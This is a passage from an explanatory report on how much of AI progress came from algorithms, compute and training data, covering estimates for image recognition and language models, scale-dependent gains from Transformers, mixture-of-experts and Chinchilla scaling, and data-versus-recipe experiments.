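Hernandez and Brown made a rough comparison of how much compute and algorithmic efficiency contributed to AI as a whole. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition up to 2018 and estimated that effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold, or 6.9 orders of magnitude. More compute accounted for 5.5 of these. Most of the increase in compute came from spending more money and running more chips at once, since Moore's law alone would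 have given roughly a tenfold increase.

### Dividing the credit among algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a fixed target by fitting one equation to more than a hundred networks, using the accuracy and training compute of each original version. Leaving out random variation, the equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C increases with training compute and with the year of publication, and D increases with the number of training images and the year. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The effect of the year stands for better algorithms. If networks published a year later reach the same accuracy with less compute, the equation attributes the difference to algorithmic progress.

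By this method, better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, but it is extremely wide. Over ten years, halving every 25 months gives a 28-fold gain, every nine months about 10,000-fold, and every four months about a billionfold. Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear sign that better algorithms had reduced the number of images a network needs.

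To divide the credit, they started with an early network and, one at a time, changed its year, compute and data to those of a later network. The improvement from each change depends on the order, so they averaged over every possible order. The table shows four of their comparisons. ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 successor to ResNet-50, and ViT-e is a very large Transformer network from 2022.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
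|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

The share of the improvement due to algorithms falls by about half because later developers added so much compute and data. The fall cannot be evidence that algorithms improved more slowly, since the equation assumes that they improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace of algorithmic progress changed. Even in the later comparisons, compute accounts for less than half of the improvement.

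As with the fast Fourier transform, the division between algorithms and compute is partly artificial. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Andrej Karpathy revisited LeCun's 1989 digit reader. Modern training techniques more than halved its error without any extra compute or data. A miniature Transformer of the kind now common in image recognition did badly with the same small amount of compute, so researchers in 1989 would have gained little from that design.

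These measurements are old, but people still use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold fall, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on Erdil and Besiroglu's rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also relies on that rate and gives the same nine months and interval. Hernandez and Brown's result works out to about 1.7-fold a year, whereas *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold a year for AI capabilities more generally.

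### The growth in research effort

Growing research effort could have hidden a shortage of ideas in image recognition too. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which they thought had probably helped sustain algorithmic progress. These figures cover all of AI, so they are only a rough guide to the effort put into image recognition.

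In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) counted the people who had published on deep learning for computer vision and estimated the returns to research, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power r. Their 90% interval for r is 0.82 to 2.42, so doubling effort would multiply efficiency by between 1.8 and 5.4.

That estimate uses a single average rate of progress for 2012 to 2022, so it cannot show whether returns fell during the decade. Erdil and colleagues also warn that it depends heavily on whom they count as a researcher. Their equation allows only for ideas that get harder to find, so the estimate assumes diminishing returns.

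## Language models after the Transformer

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Until 2017 most of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of what it has read at every step. It can use information from an earlier sentence only if the summary still contains it.

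In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each token can draw information directly from any relevant earlier token. In a feed-forward layer, the network processes each token separately. A Transformer does not have to go through a training text in order, so it also suits chips that do many calculations at once.

Researchers score language models by their loss, which falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Some loss always remains because no model can predict text perfectly.

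The Transformer is probably the clearest example of a single large improvement in modern AI, but estimates of how much progress followed it differ greatly.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adapted the statistical method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. They collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on a standard text collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a known formula for a model's loss:

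loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each token more effective by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly gains in N and D multiply to give the yearly gain in compute.

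By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, or threefold a year. Later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They could compare models directly only over shorter periods, by finding later models that matched an older one with less compute. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 halved about every 6 months, but for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, it halved only every 15 months.

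Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If this is right, the slowdown claim fails for language models, because later improvements added up to far more than the Transformer itself. They also compared the pace before and after 2018 and found no clear slowdown; if anything, progress was slightly faster afterwards. However, they had few models from before 2017 and could have missed a moderate change.

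Algorithms accounted for a shrinking share of the improvement in language models. They contributed about 41% of the gain between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because developers increased compute so quickly. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, accounting for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

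### Differences between labs

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction.

Labs decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a lab with excellent methods might already be ahead of its rivals and see no reason to pay for more data, while weaker labs use more to catch up. The formula would then underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

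Whitfill found some evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. The estimated rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill first guessed that this rate was about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole trend, progress would fall from threefold a year to about 13% a year, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to roughly threefold.

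Whitfill did not present this as a better estimate. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill also simulated the bias with a true rate of 45% a year, and the method returned 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better labs used more or less data. These numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ, but they show that the rate is hard to determine from published models alone.

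The research group Epoch AI has since estimated that the required compute falls about sixfold a year. The full paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also relied on existing models and had too little data to test whether the gains depend on the amount of compute. As a remedy, Whitfill suggested experiments in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves.

### Replacing one component at a time

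In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | What it does | Newer version compared with older | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
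| Activation function | Lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships | SwiGLU, GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Rotary, sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Normalisation | Rescales the numbers passed between layers | Before each layer, after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters during training | AdamW, SGD | 1.67-fold |
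| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Cosine, earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to an early Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

The experiment's results suggest that the components of a model are suited to one another. Putting a Model T engine into a modern car might make the car run worse than a Model T, which would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is. Replacing one part of a modern Transformer with an older version may exaggerate the value of the modern part in the same way. This is evidence against the assumption that the gains from separate improvements in machine learning simply multiply, at least for the changes in this experiment.

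Multiplying the gains from each of the four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.33-fold gain using curves fitted to many training runs, but a 2.7-fold gain using individual runs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

They also drew on other papers for the gains from improvements they had not tested, which were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain from their own experiments, these come to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger.

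### A gap that widens with compute

The ablations used very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 from each result and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute, C:

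remaining loss = k × C^(−a)

The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These small differences have large effects over many orders of magnitude of compute. A tenfold increase in compute reduces the modern Transformer's remaining loss by about 19%, while an LSTM needs a roughly 24-fold increase for the same reduction. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute grows tenfold.

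The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted curves give a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a 61-fold gain on a translation task, comparing a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 network.

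The changes made to Transformers after 2017 had little effect on the exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat them as scale-independent, meaning that the changes give the same gain at any amount of compute. This is only approximately true. If the small difference between the exponents 0.089 and 0.093 is real and persists, these changes would save about twice as much compute at the scale of 2023 models as in the experiments.

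*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines contests to train language models as quickly as possible. Architectural changes, such as new activation functions, contributed most to the record times. Most of the progress in the contest for medium-sized models came from scaling up ideas that had already worked in the small-model contest.

Scale dependence may also explain why Ho and colleagues found such a small gain from the Transformer. Their preferred formula uses the same exponents for every design, so it treats the Transformer's advantage as almost the same at every scale. As developers trained larger Transformers, the growing advantage over LSTMs would have looked like steady progress from new algorithms. Versions of the formula with exponents that could change fitted the data almost as well. The data therefore don't show whether progress came from a series of new ideas or from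 one idea that becomes more valuable with more compute.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

Developers can use additional compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it to make the model larger. By their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text.

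In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow about equally as compute increases, so 100 times as much compute calls for roughly ten times as much of each. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Their rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small size of his models, the parameters he left out of his count, and a detail of how he started each training run.

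The switch to Chinchilla scaling was an algorithmic improvement even though it did not change the Transformer, and its benefit grew with scale. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan studied but diverge at larger ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla scaling saves very little at 10²⁰ operations, but it gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² and about sevenfold at 10²³. Ho and colleagues had calculated a similar range, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to fourfold for PaLM, a much larger Google model.

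These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan scaling gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the scale-independent changes together give 2.6-fold, including an assumed 2-fold for mixture-of-experts. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

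Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so each improvement's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

| Improvement | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
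| Total | about 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent improvements therefore account for 88% of the total. Improvements after the Transformer total 3.7 × 2.6, or roughly tenfold, over about six years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on the same research, describes improvements to the core algorithm as the Transformer plus "another maybe 10×" since 2018.

The Transformer was a far larger improvement than anything that followed it within six years, which fits the first part of the slowdown claim well. But most of its gain built up gradually after 2017, as developers trained larger models, so people could see rapid progress in efficiency even though few important new algorithms appeared.

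### The choice of reference model

If an improvement is scale-dependent, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all have the same design. Each year the developer trains a new one with about four times as much compute as the last, following the historical trend.

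The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, or more than elevenfold over five years, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. In both the first year and the fifth, the models are twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so by that measure progress is 0% a year.

Both measurements are correct. The first measures how much compute a developer would need to match today's models with an LSTM, but no developer wants to do that. The second is more relevant to the slowdown claim because it comes closer to measuring whether researchers are improving on the methods they already have. An estimate that starts from 2012 can therefore show exponential progress long after useful new ideas have become rare.

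### If compute stopped growing

Progress over the whole period looks modest for models trained with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the compute used for a notable 2023 model, all the improvements together may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. By comparison, Moore's law would have made computing about 32 times cheaper over ten years.

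Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the improvement at fixed compute came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the doubling time is far longer when that switch is excluded.

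A company whose compute could never exceed 2023 levels would keep the full 352-fold efficiency gain from the Transformer, but that gain would stop growing. All further progress would have to come from new methods. Scale-independent changes after 2017 improved efficiency 2.6-fold in about six years, or 17% a year. At that pace, efficiency would take more than four years to double.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar dependence into its forecast of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. In its model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so a compute slowdown reduces AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. However, the paper assumes this link, and it also assumes that no software intelligence explosion will occur.

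In a newsletter post about software progress, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better training data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data or study reasoning training.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

Gundlach and colleagues ran all their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs, then extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the relationship between scale and the Transformer's advantage might change outside the tested range, so the advantage could grow more slowly or faster there.

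The total gain is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without keeping the measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this wider range is less informative because it includes curves that contradict their own experiments. In every case, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain.

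The conclusion that a few improvements dominate has changed much less between versions of the paper than the estimate of total progress. In an earlier abstract, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, about twice the current figure. They attributed close to 90% of it to scale-dependent improvements, almost the same share as now. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, an early version put the share at 91% at the compute levels of 2025.

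The LSTM's exponent is probably the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. To make the comparison fairer, they tested one-layer and two-layer LSTMs and kept the better one, and they removed dropout, a training technique that was making the LSTM worse. A more thorough search might still find settings that let LSTMs scale better, which would shrink the Transformer's gain.

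Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated the Transformer's advantage, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. The advantage is probably larger on long texts, where an LSTM has to compress much more into its summary.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, who also found that Transformers gain more from additional compute than LSTMs do. But several earlier studies found that changing a network's design had little effect on its exponent.

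Even if the total is right, it is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data and tokenisation could account for most of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of the total, and their rough estimates for the two multiply to about fivefold. There could also be many small improvements that nobody has measured. But closing the gap would not prove much, because Whitfill's objection applies to the 22,000-fold figure itself.

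### Mixture-of-experts

Later work challenges one of the numbers in this calculation. Feed-forward layers contain most of a Transformer's parameters and do most of its computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using more computation per token.

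Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from the mixture-of-experts design. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 training experiments and estimated a 20-fold gain over dense Transformers at 10²⁰ operations and a gain of more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵. They extrapolated the upper figure from models with at most 3.7 billion parameters.

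An earlier study by Aidan Clark and colleagues had concluded instead that the advantage disappears in large models. Krajewski and colleagues trace the disagreement to two choices in that study. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little for the larger ones, and kept each expert as large as the layer it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues trained larger models on more text and used smaller experts.

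Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found that the gain grows with compute, although their estimate is lower. They trained more than 300 models and predicted a gain of over sevenfold at 10²² operations. They then tested the prediction with a training run that used far more compute than the experiments they had based it on. The model had 17.5 billion parameters but used 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same trillion tokens with more than seven times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not run a comparable test of their LSTM curve.

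The advantage from adding experts may not always grow with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses when adding experts mainly improves the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent, which would keep the advantage about the same at every scale. Even in Krajewski and colleagues' results, the advantage grows by only about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles.

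These results make scale-dependent improvements look even more important, but they also weaken the claim that no large improvement followed the Transformer. If mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of seven or more, it is a bigger improvement than Chinchilla scaling, though much smaller than the Transformer at 2023 compute levels. Noam Shazeer and colleagues had already placed experts between the layers of an LSTM in 2017, but the technique became more valuable as developers gained more compute and learned how many experts to use and how large to make them.

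### What more compute might make possible

Scale dependence seems to make a software intelligence explosion less likely, because in that scenario AI systems improve their own software while the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought argues that scale dependence could make such an explosion either more or less likely.

The argument against an explosion relies on the future resembling the past. If much of the progress in algorithms depended on growing compute, progress with fixed compute was slower than people thought, and it will probably be slow in the future too.

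One argument that progress may not slow is that each level of compute may have its own pool of ideas, rather than all levels sharing one pool that researchers gradually empty. The ideas in each pool become useful only when developers reach that level. If so, past progress with small models is weak evidence of how many ideas are available to someone with far more compute. An intelligence explosion that began when the largest training runs used 10³² operations might produce many improvements that are worthless at 10²⁷.

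Forethought has no direct evidence that each new level of compute opens up a larger pool of ideas than the last. It relies mainly on analogies, such as the human brain, which is roughly a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate's can. Mixture-of-experts and Chinchilla scaling did become more valuable with more compute, but two examples are too few to show that the pools grow.

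More compute could also make existing ideas easier to notice. A researcher testing a scale-dependent method on a tiny model may see no benefit, or even a loss. With enough compute, the benefit can be obvious even if the researcher implements the method badly. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A poor version might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, but its advantage would still be hard to miss.

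This affects proposals to slow AI development. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depends on larger training runs, the compute limit alone would work better than its designers expected. Another plan, AI 2040, would instead let training runs grow to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought thinks slowing that progress would be difficult because the additional compute would keep making new methods worthwhile and easier to find.

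Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to estimates of r, the returns to research, which compare the growth in research effort with the growth in software efficiency. If some of the efficiency came from training larger models rather than from research, these estimates are too high. But many of them also assume that efficiency grows only threefold a year. The post's author puts the figure nearer tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, which would raise r. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he once thought, but still possible, because AI researchers might find methods that work much better at the compute levels companies already have. These could include methods that human researchers rejected because they performed badly in small experiments.

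## Better training data compared with better algorithms

GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years later, are both Transformers with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a tenfold efficiency gain every year, its author's best guess for recent progress, would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Mixture-of-experts layers and new kinds of attention can hardly account for that. Growth in compute explains part of the gap, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Much of the rest may come from the training text.

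### The argument that most progress is data progress

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (August 2025) that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress". His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. It has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data.

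Developers improve training data by filtering out web pages that a model learns little from. They also pay specialists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge put the yearly revenue of two big suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Developers also use synthetic data, which is text written by a model. This works best when a program can check the answers, because developers can then have a model produce many maths solutions and keep only the correct ones.

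Much of the work on training data makes it more similar to the tests. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests models on such questions.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, then trained models on the top tenth. These models needed 4.7 times less compute to reach a given average score than models trained on lightly cleaned web pages. The reduction ranged from 1.8-fold on a test of common-sense reasoning to 10.4-fold on a test of school science. But on 39 other benchmarks, the models scored slightly lower than models trained on data selected by an older, more general filter (44.2 compared with 46.3).

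Millidge's argument does not explain the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023. That estimate is based on loss, which better-chosen training pages probably improve much less than they improve benchmark scores. In the discussion of Millidge's post, a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' paper warned that the paper's results, which also use loss, do not show that better data caused the progress. Millidge based his argument mainly on experience. He suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more.

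*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly sorts progress since 2018 into five kinds: changes to the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes that efficiency does not capture, such as training on human feedback. Hardware tuning can yield only limited gains. A commenter on the essay cited figures showing that training runs used about 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2019 and 39% in 2025. Engineers' effort went mostly into keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

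The essay applies its breakdown to nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy. Training nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware tuning and 8 from data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, and the writer admits to having no experience training language models.

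### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, gives to every possible next token. After "she poured the milk into the", a text might continue with "bowl". The teacher's probabilities also show that "glass" and "jug" were likely and "Tuesday" was not, so the student learns more from each token. Developers can also train the student on text the teacher wrote.

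Distillation can make efficiency gains look much larger than they are. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, while using 3% of the compute. Counting only the student's training compute gives a 33-fold gain. But if training BERT took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3, producing the first student took 103 units. If ten students share the teacher, the average is 13 units per student. Epoch AI notes that researchers typically leave out the teacher's compute, and that the same problem arises with synthetic data.

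In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation saves compute. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, then fitted a formula that can include the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and run the teacher to produce its probabilities. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, the student is always worse than a model of the same size trained directly with all the compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that increases with the student's size. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well.

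Distillation helps companies that are behind more than those in front, because a company with the best model has no better one to learn from. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training on its models' outputs.

Distillation can produce steady gains in small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason why the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. One commenter objected that inventing distillation gives a single jump. The writer replied that a model of fixed size keeps improving as the models it learns from improve. If so, these gains depend on progress in the best models and would slow soon after that progress did.

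### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text corpus and one published training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings). The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web scrape, and its creators trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

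Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, with the same tokeniser and passage length throughout. They tried several model sizes at each budget to find the best one, and repeated the runs behind their main estimates at least three times. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss would have favoured whichever corpus was most like the test text. They calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and corpora needed to match an older one's score.

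| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The separate totals are for 10¹⁹ operations, and the joint total is the yearly rate compounded over six years.

The experiment starts after the switch to the Transformer, so it is direct evidence about progress after that improvement. The gain from new recipes is close to the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for scale-independent changes since 2017, although they measured loss and included mixture-of-experts. New recipes improved efficiency only modestly by both measures, while better data improved it much more, at least on these benchmarks and at this scale.

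Neither recipes nor data improved steadily. The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but gave much worse scores. It includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, which may do little for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The corpora would probably have ranked differently on a benchmark of programming problems. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

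### Why the gains do not multiply

If the two separate gains multiplied, the newest recipe and corpus together would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest (12.0 × 3.7). The measured joint gain is a third of that. Random error does not easily explain the difference, because within one standard deviation of the yearly rates, the joint gain is 11- to 20-fold and the product of the separate gains is at least 26-fold.

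The shortfall makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from data. Suppose both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus. Changing the data first gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new data then multiplies that by about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain in the first order and 52% in the second. The average is 72%, so data probably contributed more than recipes, but the exact share depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

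Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and found that the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But they measured these effects in test points. If better data adds 8 points and a better recipe adds 4, using both may well add 12. The extra compute that would give the same 12-point gain depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, so effects that add in points need not multiply in compute.

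Gundlach and colleagues found a shortfall of nearly the same size when they combined the parts of a modern Transformer. Two small experiments cannot establish a general rule, but they are evidence against even the weak form of the compounding view. Forecasters who multiply gains measured separately in different papers will probably overestimate the total.

### Whether the results hold for large models

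Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train a notable 2023 model. They suspect recipes mattered mainly by making large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend too long waiting for data. A change that prevents these problems brings no measurable gain in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. The 3.7-fold figure could therefore greatly understate the value of better algorithms. It also leaves out better tokenisers and everything after the initial training, including reinforcement learning.

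Better data may help large models less than small ones. A large model can learn something even from a lot of mediocre text, while a small model has little capacity to spare for it. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) tested whether large models need filtered training data. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2%. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five seemed likely to stay better than the unfiltered text however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after many passes through it. They even benefited from extra documents with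 the words in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues predict from larger versions of the experiment that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is nearly 100 million times the compute of a notable 2023 model, so filtering should remain useful for a long time. At 6 × 10²² operations, models trained on text selected to match benchmarks still scored 66.5, compared with 63.3 without that selection. But the advantage of strict filtering probably shrinks as compute grows, unlike the Transformer's advantage.

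### Whether better data can keep coming

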